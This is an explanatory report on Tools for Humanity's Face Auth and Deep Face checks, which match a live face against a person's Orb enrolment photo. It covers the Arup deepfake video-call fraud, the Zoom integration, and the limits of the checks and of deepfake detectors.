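# Face Auth and Deep Face: World's face-matching tools against deepfake impersonation

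## Deepfaked callers and the enrolled face World checks against

Face Auth and Deep Face are two identity checks from Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, an identity and cryptocurrency project. Both compare a person's live face with the photograph that World's camera device, the Orb, took when that person enrolled. They are meant to prevent impersonation, especially by deepfakes, which are video, images or sound that AI has generated or altered to imitate a real person. World gave a fraud against the British engineering firm Arup as an example of the danger in an October 2026 post, which Torpey (2026) reproduced in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*.

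In January 2024, someone posing as the chief financial officer (CFO) of Arup's head office emailed an employee in Hong Kong and proposed a group video call about confidential transactions, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written answer to the city's legislature that does not name the firm. On the call, the employee saw between four and six other people and recognised some as finance staff from headquarters, The Standard reported in *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting*. The "CFO" gave instructions for transfers and ended the meeting abruptly. More instructions came by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts.

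Everyone else on the call was fake. Police said the fraudsters had found video and audio of the people they imitated on YouTube and had recorded the meeting in advance, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). Arup confirmed that May that it was the victim and that "fake voices and images were used", Prakash (2024) reported in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm*. A spokesperson added that nobody had compromised its internal systems. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting head office in the UK. Reports differ on the timing, with Prakash giving one week between the first contact and the company's inquiry, and The Standard giving a week of transfers and another week before anyone noticed.

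The employee had suspected that the email was phishing. The call removed that suspicion because the people on it looked and sounded like colleagues, according to *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), a notice on a University of Hong Kong site. Seeing the sender's face is a sensible way to settle doubts about an email, but here it made the scam more believable. Seeing several familiar faces at once probably added to the effect. Baron Chan, the police superintendent who described the case, said earlier scams had mostly relied on one-to-one calls.

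The recording's weakness was that it could not respond to anything. Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test the caller through the content of the conversation, and to confirm any request for money by telephone. A recorded CFO would have failed the head-turning test, but an employee has to be suspicious enough to ask for it, and few junior employees will ask that of their CFO. In May 2024, an employee of another multinational in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes on a video conference with a fake CFO, who ordered the transfer of almost HK$4 million.

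### How large the problem is

Published figures are of different kinds, and most cover far more than fake video calls. The Hong Kong police counted three fraud cases involving deepfakes between the start of 2023, when they began keeping separate statistics, and the end of May 2024. Two were the video calls just described. In the third, a syndicate used face-swapping software to apply for online loans under stolen identities.

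The best recent count for the United States is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The category closest to the Arup case is business email compromise, in which criminals imitate an executive or supplier to redirect payments. It accounted for 135 of the AI-related complaints and $30 million in losses, slightly more than Arup alone lost. Those figures also include emails written by chatbots and cloned voices on the telephone.

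The FBI's count is almost certainly too low. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million*, it covers schemes "referencing AI", so it misses victims who never realised that a face or voice was synthetic, and the FBI itself believes that many victims of investment scams do not know how far AI was involved. The Consumer Federation of America has therefore estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's count, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is roughly the same multiple of the FBI's total. The AI figure therefore looks like a general correction for unreported crime and probably contains little separate evidence about deepfakes.

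Zoom (2026), announcing its partnership with Tools for Humanity, cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that AI-enabled fraud losses in the US will grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is hard to reconcile with reports to the FBI. Victims reported $12.5 billion in losses from all internet crime that year, only slightly more than Deloitte's figure for AI-enabled fraud alone. Deepfaked calls are probably a small part of reported fraud, though a single successful one can cost the victim tens of millions of dollars.

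### Detecting a fake and verifying a person

Companies that don't want to rely only on employees to spot deepfaked callers can use detection or verification. Deepfake detection software looks for signs of AI generation or manipulation in the video or audio. Verification requires evidence that a known, living person is behind the video, without judging whether the video itself is authentic. Detection can be used on any caller, but it has to keep improving as deepfakes do. SecurityWeek's *Worldcoin*, a 2024 article on the project, calls it an open question whether technology will ever detect deepfakes better than it creates them. Verification doesn't have to keep up with deepfakes in this way, but it covers only people who have enrolled beforehand. Zoom, which also has its own detection tool, argues that meetings need both.

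World takes the verification approach. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project in 2019. It was called Worldcoin until October 2024, when it shortened the name to put identity ahead of cryptocurrency, as Axios reported in *Altman's new World* (2024), though some people who enrol still receive its digital coins. Its main product is World ID, a credential that in its strongest form certifies that the holder is a unique human without giving a name. Weaker forms rest on a selfie or a government document, and each company that accepts World ID decides which level it requires. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, according to company figures reported in Axios's *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. Face Auth and Deep Face need the strongest form because only a visit to an Orb produces the photograph they compare against.

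### Enrolment at the Orb

The Orb is a sphere about the size of a football. WorldDAO's *Privacy*, a chapter of World's white paper, and the SecurityWeek article between them give the sequence of an enrolment:

1. The user installs World App, which generates the cryptographic keys for the World ID. The phone also generates a pair of keys for the images: a public key, with which others can encrypt data for this user, and a private key, which alone can decrypt it.
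2. The Orb photographs the face and both irises, and decides on the spot whether a living human is in front of it.
3. The Orb converts the iris pictures into a string of bits, the iris code. World's system compares this code with those of people who enrolled earlier, and issues a World ID only if it finds no match.
4. The Orb puts the images and the data it derived from them into a package, encrypts the package for the user's phone and signs it.
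5. The package passes through a World server, which cannot decrypt it, to the phone. The Orb and the server then delete their copies.

The comparison in the third step has to tolerate small differences, because no two pictures of an iris are identical. Light and angle vary, and an eyelid may cover part of the texture. The Orb applies a set of filters (two-dimensional Gabor filters) at many points of the iris. Each filter returns a complex number, which has a magnitude and a phase. The software discards the magnitude and rounds the phase to one of four values, which it stores as two bits. These pairs of bits, placed in a row, make up the code. To compare two codes, the system measures their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ, and ignores positions that an eyelid hid. If the distance is below a set threshold, the system treats the two codes as coming from the same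 iris. An ordinary hash, a digital fingerprint of the image, would not work for this comparison because a tiny change in the picture yields a completely different hash.

World calls the last two steps Personal Custody, which it introduced in 2024. Until then it deleted the images by default, as Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* explains, which left nothing to compare a face with later. Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2025), in force since 19 December 2025, commits to keeping the data on the Orb only for the seconds that verification takes, after which only the user has a copy.

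Something derived from the iris has to remain elsewhere so that the system can recognise a person who comes back for a second World ID. This process does not use the face photograph. According to the older white paper, World keeps the encrypted iris code permanently, even if the user asks for deletion. Under the newer policy, Tools for Humanity anonymises the code by multi-party computation, in which several computers work out a joint result from fragments of data. On its product page, the company describes what remains as protected fragments of numerical codes.

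How much of this to believe depends partly on trust in the company. In *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, said that "everything is open source and auditable" and that nobody has to hand over a photo. On its product page, however, the company claims only that "much of the Orb" is open source. The analyst firm Forrester reports the account of encryption and deletion as the vendor's claim in *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. Regulators in several countries have objected to World collecting the images at all.

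### What the signature adds, and why the face stays

A digital signature is a number that a device computes from data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this device produced the signature and that nobody has altered the data since. The Orb keeps its signing key in a secure element, a chip designed to make secrets hard to extract. WorldDAO's *The Orb*, another chapter of the white paper, says the Orb signs iris codes to show that they come from a genuine Orb and not from "an attacker's laptop".

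The face photograph needs a signature for the same reason. Without one, a thief who had taken over someone's World ID could replace the stored picture with one of his own face, and his later selfies would match it. With the signature, software on the phone can reject any reference photograph that did not come from an Orb. This protection depends on the Orb being secure. WorldDAO's *World ID* acknowledges that whoever compromised an Orb could in theory produce counterfeit World IDs. It proposes that the Worldcoin Foundation, the project's steward, put credentials from such a device on a deny list, after which honest users would enrol again. The signature also does not verify anything that happens after enrolment, including whether the selfie that the phone later compares with the photograph is genuine.

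World uses the iris to check that a person has not enrolled before, and keeps a face for the easier task of comparing someone with their own enrolled image. The first check compares a newcomer with everyone enrolled, so the expected number of false matches is the error rate multiplied by the number of comparisons. A face matcher that confused one pair of strangers in a million, a rate chosen for illustration, would produce about 18 false matches for each newcomer among 17.9 million enrolled people, and honest people could not enrol. At the same error rate, a random stranger would pass a one-to-one match once in a million attempts. WorldDAO accordingly holds that faces contain enough information for one-to-one matching, but that uniqueness on a global scale requires the iris.

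Checking a face is also more practical than checking an iris, which in World's design requires going back to an Orb. The white paper compares this to visiting a notary. A selfie needs only a phone. Face Auth compares a live selfie with the stored photograph on the user's own device, according to a Worldcoin release carried by The Manila Times (2024), and Deep Face adds the face on a video call to the comparison. Faces change with age, which is one reason World preferred the iris for establishing uniqueness, so the reference photograph will become less reliable over the years, while the iris code should not.

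### World's case for a prior check

Adrian Ludwig, the security chief of Tools for Humanity, told SecurityWeek in 2024 that the company's thinking started with fake accounts. A small number of bad actors can create accounts in bulk and hide behind them to spread malware, sway opinion or manipulate a dating site. In this view, the first step is to establish whether an online identity belongs to a human, and everything else about identity builds on the answer. Asked whether World ID could also help against deepfakes, Ludwig said "the short answer is yes" and that the project would help people tell what humans produce online from what bots produce.

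Altman makes a similar argument. Axios reported that he told an audience in October 2024 that he and his colleagues had thought early on that "it would be great to have ways for people to authenticate personhood", and that AI was only one of the reasons. His co-founder Alex Blania, chief executive of Tools for Humanity, said at the same event that governments had first asked why anyone needed such data, but that their tone had changed "quite drastically" within a year as deepfakes and bots became a real problem. In April 2026 Sada told Axios, "When anything can be fake, you don't know who and what to trust." World used almost the same words in its press release and offered World ID as the remedy. The argument is that if AI can imitate any face or voice, trust has to come from an earlier check of a real person, which doesn't depend on how good the imitation is.

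Critics point out that one of Altman's companies makes fakes easier to produce while another, as Torpey puts it, sells proof that a person isn't one. OpenAI released the video app Sora 2 in September 2025, and realistic AI videos of Altman soon filled its feed. Altman has rejected the charge that he is creating a problem in one place to solve it in another, and the face check may work whether or not that charge is fair.

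A more serious problem is that the argument from fake accounts does not apply to the Arup case. The people who robbed Arup were human, and any of them could have received a valid World ID from an Orb. Proof that some unique human was behind the CFO's picture would not have helped the employee, who needed to link the face on the screen to one particular enrolled person. Of everything the Orb produces, only the signed face photograph can provide that link on an ordinary video call.

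## Face Auth: checking that the user is the person who enrolled

World first used the signed face photograph on phones, to stop people from using someone else's World ID. A World ID is in practice a set of cryptographic keys in an app, so whoever controls the app can use it. In May 2023 the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that people in China, where World did not operate, were buying iris scans from Cambodia and Africa for as little as $30, according to the crypto news site The Block. BlockBeats did not make clear whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had registered with them, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*.

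World told The Block that someone had paid people to enrol at an Orb and have the World ID delivered to "a third party's World App rather than their own", which didn't require forging an iris. Haig reports in *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* that the company had found "a few hundred instances" among more than 1.7 million sign-ups. That is roughly one in 5,000, counting only the sales the company noticed.

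The trade continued. In 2024 Singapore was investigating seven people. Haig describes them as suspected of selling Worldcoin accounts, while Biometric Update's *Worldcoin pilots face biometrics, arrives in Poland* describes them as accused of buying and selling the coins. Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister, told parliament that Worldcoin itself did not provide a payment service under Singapore's law, but that people who traded its cryptocurrency for profit might. According to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*, the crypto investigator ZachXBT accused World in 2026 of allowing a black market in verified accounts to develop. Such sales undermine World's main promise, because someone who buys a hundred World IDs can pass as a hundred different people.

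### From World ID 2.0 to the pilot

World announced a face check in December 2023 as part of World ID 2.0, an upgrade that let apps choose between three levels of assurance. The lowest, "Device", required only a trusted phone. The next, "Orb", let users prove that they were "currently holding an Orb-verified World ID on a trusted device" (Worldcoin, *Introducing World ID 2.0*). Because someone could hold a World ID issued to another person, the highest level, "Orb+", was meant to add a face check. The company wrote that the experience would be "similar to unlocking your phone with your face" (quoted in Perala, 2023, *Worldcoin Embraces Selfie-based Authentication in 'World ID 2.0'*). Worldcoin's *Verification Levels*, an undated page for developers, rates the three levels "medium", "strong" and "very strong", and lists Orb+ as still "coming soon".

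According to WorldDAO, only people with their Orb images on their phones can use the check. People whose images World deleted before it introduced Personal Custody therefore presumably have to visit an Orb again.

World began piloting Face Auth in select locations on 19 September 2024, when about 6.7 million people had enrolled at an Orb. World described it as a "private 1:1 face comparison" for online purchases, financial transactions and secure sign-ins, according to The Block's *Worldcoin testing facial recognition for its World App* (2024). Worldcoin (2024) announced the feature's launch in a release from Mexico City on 27 September.

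World's product page now lists Face Auth as the purpose of the face images. Deep Face builds on the same check. At an event in April 2026, World also demonstrated a selfie step for authorising AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Companies that accept World ID choose whether to require a face check, so not every use involves one.

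### How the check works

The release from Mexico describes three steps, all of which take place on the user's phone:

1. World App asks the user to take a selfie.
2. The app compares the selfie with the Orb image, which the phone stores in encrypted form.
3. If the two match, the app lets the user go ahead with the login or transaction.

A face check also needs a liveness check before the comparison, to test that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph, mask or replayed video. Without one, a thief could pass by holding the owner's picture up to the camera. The release does not mention a liveness check. World may well run one, as it does for another selfie product, but readers cannot tell from the release which attacks it would stop.

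Face recognition software usually compares two faces by converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face, and measuring how similar the lists are. It accepts the match if the similarity is above a set threshold. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more rightful owners, for example in bad light or some years after enrolment.

Face Auth can use a more forgiving threshold than a search for duplicates could, because it compares the selfie with only one face. Even if one stranger in 10,000 looked similar enough to pass, a thief who stole a phone at random would almost certainly fail. Ageing may also be less of a problem than it seems, because a World ID now lasts only "a few years, like a driving licence", according to TechRadar's *‘The face thing is probably going to break’*. World could take a new photograph at renewal.

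Because the comparison happens on the phone, neither World nor Tools for Humanity receives the selfie. But the company requesting the check has to trust a result from a device it doesn't control. WorldDAO acknowledges that there is "no absolute assurance" that the phone runs the right code or that the camera input is real. It mentions research into zero-knowledge machine learning, which could let a phone prove that it ran a particular neural network without revealing the picture. Even with such a proof, the picture itself could be fake.

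### What Face Auth adds to Face ID

Apple's Face ID also compares a live face with a stored one, but the stored face is that of whoever set it up on the phone. According to Ping Identity's *Why Facial Biometrics Are Critical to High Assurance Identity Verification*, someone who knows the phone's PIN can enrol a new face and then open apps that rely on Face ID alone, and those apps cannot detect the change of user. Ping Identity sells identity verification, so it has an interest in making this criticism, but the weakness it describes matters for sold World IDs. A buyer who receives a phone and its PIN can add their own face to Face ID, but cannot replace the Orb image with their own because the replacement would lack an Orb's signature.

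This advantage concerns whose face the software looks for, not how well it recognises that face. According to Cult of Mac, Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID at one in a million, but some identical twins and a cheap mask have fooled it. World's announcements of Face Auth contain no comparable figure. ID Tech's *Worldcoin Looks to Bolster World ID Security with Facial Recognition* (2024) presents Face Auth as an attempt to improve accuracy and so address the problem of twins. An iris scan might tell twins apart, but it is hard to see how Face Auth would, because it compares faces, and using a photograph from an Orb doesn't change how alike two faces are.

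### The thief and the seller

Suppose a thief steals a phone and knows its passcode. If an app requires only proof of an Orb-verified World ID, the thief can provide it, because the keys are on the phone. If the app requires Face Auth, World App compares the thief's selfie with the owner's Orb image and rejects the selfie. The owner can go to an Orb and reset the World ID, an option that came with World ID 2.0, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin adds face biometrics, major consumer platforms in digital ID upgrade*.

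A more skilled thief could try to imitate the owner's face or alter the app so that it reports a match. Both are easier with a stolen phone than in most other settings, because the thief can keep the device for as long as the attack takes and it probably contains many pictures of the owner.

Face Auth cannot stop an owner from selling a World ID and then taking a selfie whenever the buyer needs one. Each selfie correctly matches, because the person in it is the one who enrolled. Haig quotes Worldcoin as saying that Face Auth lets only the person who enrolled use a World ID, and that it defends against someone who "steals (or purchases)" a phone. It defends against a purchase only if the seller stops cooperating after the sale. WorldDAO, by contrast, concedes that its defences cannot completely prevent collusion, such as bribing people to vote a particular way.

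Face Auth makes buying World IDs less attractive. In 2023, people could reportedly buy one outright for $30. With regular face checks, the buyer needs the seller's help repeatedly, and the seller can raise the price or reset the World ID at an Orb. That is probably a serious obstacle to running hundreds of accounts, but much less of one to borrowing a relative's. It also depends on how often apps require the check. If an app checks only at sign-up, the seller can give the buyer the phone the next day. A willing seller could also record enough video for the buyer to make a good deepfake.

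### Evidence on accuracy and security

There appears to be no public error rate, liveness certificate, independent audit or source code for Face Auth itself, though World may have unpublished evidence. The Worldcoin Foundation planned to open-source the technology at some point after the pilot, according to Haig.

Other companies do publish results for this kind of software. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logins, certifies face verification products after accredited laboratories test them. In its tests, one product accepted 0.00% of strangers and rejected 4.40% of rightful users, or about one in 23. It also accepted 1.76% of attempts to imitate an enrolled person, or about one in 57. The last figure is the most relevant to deepfakes, and no one could have inferred it from the result for strangers. Similar figures for Face Auth would let companies judge how far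 to trust a match.

Audits of other parts of World's system cannot fill this gap. Least Authority's *Mobile IrisCode Self-Custody Upgrade* (2025), for example, examines the security of iris codes on the phone. Even if the Orb worked perfectly, that would not establish how well an ordinary phone recognises a face or detects a fake one.

World has also been inconsistent about how much should depend on the check. In its 2024 post on Personal Custody, Worldcoin recommended face authentication for "high security applications". WorldDAO's white paper recommends reserving it for "applications with lower stakes", because the phone cannot offer the same guarantees as the Orb. The recommendations are partly compatible, because a face check makes a World ID more secure, though less secure than returning to an Orb for an iris scan would. But they conflict for a large payment, and the white paper gives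 better reasons for its recommendation.

### Will "the face thing" break?

In April 2026 TechRadar asked Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity why Face ID was not enough if banking apps already relied on it. Sada replied that it was "really good for authentication, but not for verification" and that a determined attacker could break it with AI or a mask. He added that as AI became more powerful, "the face thing is probably going to break".

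Sada was talking about Face ID, but Face Auth also authenticates people by recognising a returning user, so his warning applies to nearly everything it does after enrolment. The warning largely doesn't apply to enrolment itself, where World relies on the Orb, which has infrared sensors and sees the person directly, to establish that someone is a unique human. Face Auth may even be easier to fool than Face ID, which can use the iPhone's infrared sensors, whereas World describes its check simply as a selfie.

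The Orb's signature protects the stored photograph but not the selfie. An attacker who can replace the app's camera feed with generated video needs only a good deepfake of the owner, which will match the Orb image just as the owner's real face would. More accurate matching would not help, because the deepfake shows the right face. The defence has to come from the liveness check and the phone's resistance to tampering.

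Sada's colleague Steven Smith, then head of protocol at Tools for Humanity, had already argued in 2024 that selfie biometrics can't reliably show that someone is a real person, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin developer argues against selfie biometrics as effective proof of humanity*. He was arguing for World's approach over other remote checks, and Face Auth differs from those because the user first enrols in person. But if a selfie can't show that a real person is present, it also can't show that the enrolled person is.

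### Selfie Check

Smith's objection applies most directly to one of World's own products, Selfie Check, which lets people verify themselves without visiting an Orb. World presented it in April 2026 with the World ID 4.0 upgrade. "Take a selfie and 'boom, you're in,'" said Daniel Shorr of Tools for Humanity, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Selfie Check combines face biometrics with liveness detection, and World ranks it as the least assured of the three forms of World ID.

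Selfie Check is easy to confuse with Face Auth because both ask the user for a selfie. Biometric Update wrote that World had been piloting Selfie Check in 2024, but this probably refers to Face Auth. Someone who has never visited an Orb has no Orb image, so Selfie Check cannot confirm that they are the person who enrolled at one. Passing Selfie Check is evidence that a live person took the selfie, and the strength of that evidence depends on the liveness detection. A fraudster who passed with a synthetic face would hold the weakest kind of World ID and could not use it for Face Auth or Deep Face.

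## Deep Face: matching the face on a video call

Face Auth links the person holding a phone to an Orb enrolment. It would not have helped the employee at Arup, who saw only faces on a screen, not who was holding which phone. Deep Face adds the face on the call to the comparison. World has offered it in three forms since 2024, but a video-calling company has cooperated only on the latest.

World announced Deep Face in October 2024 for FaceTime, WhatsApp and Zoom, and reportedly said that it had "solved deepfakes". It had no partnership with the services' owners, Apple, Meta and Zoom. Blania told WIRED that the software would run locally on a Mac, over the video chat. World would not have needed anyone's permission for this. But software outside the calling app cannot mark a participant's picture for everyone on the call, so each person who wanted the assurance would presumably have had to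 install World's software.

In July 2025 World piloted another version inside World App. Anyone could send a request, even without having visited an Orb, but only an Orb-verified person could answer it. An employee who suspected nothing would not have thought to send one. The police advice to have a caller turn their head has the same weakness.

The Zoom integration followed on 17 April 2026, when Zoom invited organisations to join a beta. It became generally available to Zoom's enterprise customers on 18 October as World ID for Zoom. Blania presented it at Money20/20, a financial technology conference in Las Vegas, as part of a package for banks that also includes the World ID app and AgentKit, World's tools for AI agents. Tools for Humanity has joined Zoom's exchange programme for independent software vendors, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表*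 (2026). The partnership gives World access to the call's video and a place on the participant's tile to display the result, both of which it lacked in 2024.

### Three pictures of one face

A participant must first have enrolled at an Orb and have the Orb image on their phone. World's sales deck, which Torpey quotes, calls the check a "3-way match". It works as follows, according to Zoom:

1. When the participant joins, Zoom's Realtime Media Streams (RTMS), a service that gives outside apps a meeting's live media, supplies a frame from the participant's video.
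2. The participant takes a Face Auth selfie in World App.
3. The app checks that the frame, the selfie and the Orb image match.
4. If they do, a badge appears on the participant's video tile and profile. The beta called it "Verified Human", and it is now the Human badge.

Leaving out any of the three pictures would allow a different fraud. With only the selfie and the Orb image, an enrolled person could take the selfie while a deepfake appeared on the call. With only the video frame and the Orb image, a thief who had the owner's phone could pass by showing a deepfake of the owner. The frame and the selfie alone would show that the same face was in front of both cameras, but would not link that face to an enrolment.

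Taking the frame from Zoom's stream also makes cheating harder. If the caller's own software supplied the frame, the caller could show one face to World App and another to the meeting.

The frame does little, however, against a good deepfake of someone who has enrolled, because the fake face should match that person's Orb image. The attacker's main obstacles are getting the person's phone and producing a selfie that passes Face Auth on it. Deep Face therefore depends on Face Auth's liveness check and on the phone's resistance to tampering, about which World has published little.

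Some press accounts make the comparison sound more certain than it is. The Next Web (2026) says the video feed is checked against an "iris-scanned biometric profile", but Deep Face uses the face photograph, not the iris. UC Today calls the comparison a "cryptographic match". Cryptography can prove that an Orb signed the photograph, but the match depends on a similarity threshold, as in other face recognition.

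World appears to have published no error rates for Deep Face, but a rough estimate is possible from the FIDO Alliance's tests, in which one face verification product rejected 4.4% of rightful users. If Deep Face compared both the frame and the selfie with the Orb image, and each comparison failed that often and independently, nearly 9% of honest participants would fail their first attempt. In a meeting of ten, the chance of at least one failure would be about 59%. These figures could be too high, because an outdated Orb image would affect both comparisons and the errors would probably overlap. They could also be too low, because a frame from a badly lit laptop camera could easily fail more often than a selfie.

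### Where the pictures go

The Orb image is already on the phone, the participant takes the selfie there, and Zoom says the confirmation happens on the device. The video frame, however, comes from the participant's computer, which sends the video to Zoom, as in any call. RTMS then makes it available to World's software. Zoom's announcement does not explain how the frame gets to the phone. RTMS is meant to send media to outside developers, so the frame probably passes through a server that Tools for Humanity runs. In that case, the comparison could still happen entirely on the phone, as Zoom describes, but a picture of the participant's face would already have passed through another company's server.

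A company considering the product should ask whether such a server can read or keep the frame, and what else in the meeting the app can access. It should also ask whether the check works in end-to-end encrypted meetings. Zoom's servers cannot read the video in those, so the participant's own device would presumably have to supply the frame.

The announcement says that "No data is shared with Zoom or other participants." This cannot be literally true, because Zoom carries the video that the frame comes from and must receive the result to display the badge. Further down, Zoom limits the promise to "no personal data", which most plausibly covers the Orb image, the selfie and any numbers the app derives from them. It does not cover the outcome, because customers receive attestations that a participant is human and matches their enrolment. World ID gives no name, but the badge belongs to a Zoom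 account, which in a workplace normally has one, so an employer can probably see which employees have verified.

### A badge that outlasts the check

In April, Zoom described a check that participants would complete when they joined a call. By October, one check kept the badge active on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and employers could extend this to 30 days, according to the help page that Torpey cites. Everyone on the call sees the badge, whether or not they use World. With the 30-day setting, someone with five calls each working day could show the badge in more than 100 calls after taking a single selfie. Zoom and World both describe the product as working in "real time", but this is true only of the check, which may have happened weeks before the call.

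Hosts can turn on the Deep Face Waiting Room, which holds people outside the meeting until they verify. During a call, participants can also ask someone to verify, according to Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings*. Jeff John Roberts notes in Nusca's Fortune newsletter that companies can reserve these measures for sensitive calls.

The waiting room is probably the better protection against a fake CFO, because everyone has to verify their face before joining. In an open meeting, a junior employee may be as reluctant to ask the CFO for a selfie as to ask them to turn their head. A missing badge is also weak evidence of a fake in an open meeting where few people have enrolled, since most honest colleagues won't have one either. But the waiting room also keeps out clients and suppliers who have never visited an Orb.

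Zoom's announcement doesn't specify whether someone whose badge is still active has to take a new selfie to get through the waiting room. If they don't, a host who turns on the waiting room for a call about a large payment may be relying on a check from last month.

### The stage demonstration

World showed Deep Face at its "Lift Off" event in April 2026. Eric Yuan, Zoom's founder, appeared on screen with the verification icon in the corner of his window. Blania was due to host the event with Altman but was unexpectedly in hospital. Biometric Update reported that the audience saw a live deepfake of Blania, and that the real Blania then completed the selfie verification from a hospital bed.

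This company demonstration showed that one cooperative user could complete the check remotely, but it was not a test. World chose the deepfake and the conditions, and it is unclear from the report whether anyone tried to get the fake Blania through the check. One success on stage also cannot establish how often the system rejects honest users or accepts attackers.

Tawanda Mahere, a product manager at World, told the audience that other tools generally analyse pixels, while Deep Face provides a "hardware-backed root of trust to give you real-time proof of presence". A root of trust is a component that the rest of a system must trust, here the Orb with its signing chip. But the Orb authenticates only the enrolment photograph, not the selfie or the webcam frame.

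There appears to be no published independent test of Deep Face. In a useful test, outside attackers would feed deepfakes into both the Zoom call and the phone's camera, and the testers would report how many deepfakes got through and how many honest users the system rejected.

### Four callers on an Arup-style call

Suppose a company uses World ID for Zoom, and an employee joins a call in which someone who appears to be the CFO orders a series of transfers. The badge's usefulness depends on who is actually on the other end. The outcomes below are inferred from Zoom's and World's product descriptions, since nobody seems to have published tests of these cases.

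The Arup fraudsters most resemble a caller who shows a deepfake of the CFO and has no World ID. This caller has no Orb image to match, so he cannot earn a badge. The waiting room would keep him out. Without it, he could still join, and the employee would have to notice the missing badge and treat it as a warning. If everyone at headquarters normally had a badge, a whole screen of colleagues without them would look odd. This assumes that the caller uses his own account. If he has broken into the CFO's Zoom account while its badge is active, he may not need to pass a check.

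A fraudster who has his own World ID can take a selfie that matches his own Orb image. If the call shows the CFO's face at that moment, the frame does not match and the check fails. The frame matters most in this case, because Face Auth alone would have accepted him. However, he could pass the check with his own face and then turn on the deepfake. Neither Zoom's announcement nor Torpey's account of the help page mentions further checks of the video while the badge is active, so the badge would probably stay. A new check would expose him if someone requested one.

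The check cannot catch a real, enrolled stranger who joins under the CFO's name without a deepfake. The frame, the selfie and the Orb image all show the same living person, so the badge correctly appears. Zoom promises only that a participant "is a human and matches their enrollment", and the enrolment contains no name or job title. Forrester likewise says the Orb offers proof of human but "is not an identity provider". Roberts, in Nusca's newsletter, reports that the badge signals that people are who they claim to be, but Zoom's narrower wording is the safer guide.

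Zoom's account controls determine what name the stranger can display. A company can require participants to sign in with a company account and stop them from changing their display names. If the stranger has taken over the CFO's account, his own World ID should not work there as long as Zoom or World ties the account to one particular World ID. Otherwise, he can verify as himself and appear with the CFO's name and a badge. Zoom's announcement does not make clear whether accounts are tied in this way. World's offer to set up an Orb in a client's office could help, because the employer could check each employee's identity at enrolment and record which World ID belongs to whom. However, the offer as Torpey reports it covers only enrolment.

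An employee who knows the CFO can fill part of this gap, because they will see that the stranger has the wrong face. At Arup the employee did recognise colleagues, but the faces were fake. If a fresh check shows that the face on the screen belongs to a living, enrolled person, recognising that face becomes good evidence again. This doesn't help a new employee who has never seen the CFO, or a bank dealing with a customer for the first time.

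Finally, the CFO may pass the check honestly in the morning and lose control of the session in the afternoon. A colleague might use an unlocked laptop, or a thief might log in to the account from elsewhere. The badge shows that the enrolled person was present earlier, and it may stay on the account until it expires. If the thief adds a deepfake, the employee sees the right name, the right face and a badge. The company has to prevent this with screen locks, strong logins and the ability to end stolen sessions, and a 30-day badge gives a thief much longer to exploit any lapse than a 24-hour one. World claims that its upgraded protocol lets companies confirm "that the same verified human is present across an ongoing interaction", according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. That claim is about World ID in general. The Zoom badge can last a day on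 one selfie, which suggests that the Zoom product does not do this by default.

Asking for a new check just before a payment would deal with most of these problems, because the thief would then need the CFO's phone and face. The thief might still get both by having an accomplice phone the real CFO during the deepfake call, claim there is a login problem, and ask for a selfie in World App. The selfie would be genuine and the fake frame would resemble the Orb image, so all three pictures could match. Whether this worked would depend on how clearly World App shows which meeting the selfie is for, and on whether the CFO reads it.

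## What reviewers, competitors and regulators dispute

### Verification against detection

When Zoom and World partnered in April 2026, Zoom's marketplace already offered deepfake detectors from Pindrop, Reality Defender and Resemble AI, according to The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman's World* (2026). Both companies said that tools that inspect video frame by frame were becoming less reliable because video models were improving quickly. Deep Face compares the caller with an earlier photograph, so in their view it does not have to keep up with improvements in video models.

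Recent tests support what they say about detectors. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent detectors on 2,420 AI-generated clips of a person speaking and 271 real ones. Its main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on an older collection of deepfakes, but only between 44% and 70% on the new clips. The detector that had done best on the older collection fell to 50%. People also did badly, recognising only 52.6% of the fakes and mistaking about a quarter of the real clips for fakes.

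All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so the test mainly shows how poorly old training data prepares a detector for new video models. A vendor that retrains its software every month might do much better. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues for constant updating, though it also cites a finding that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024.

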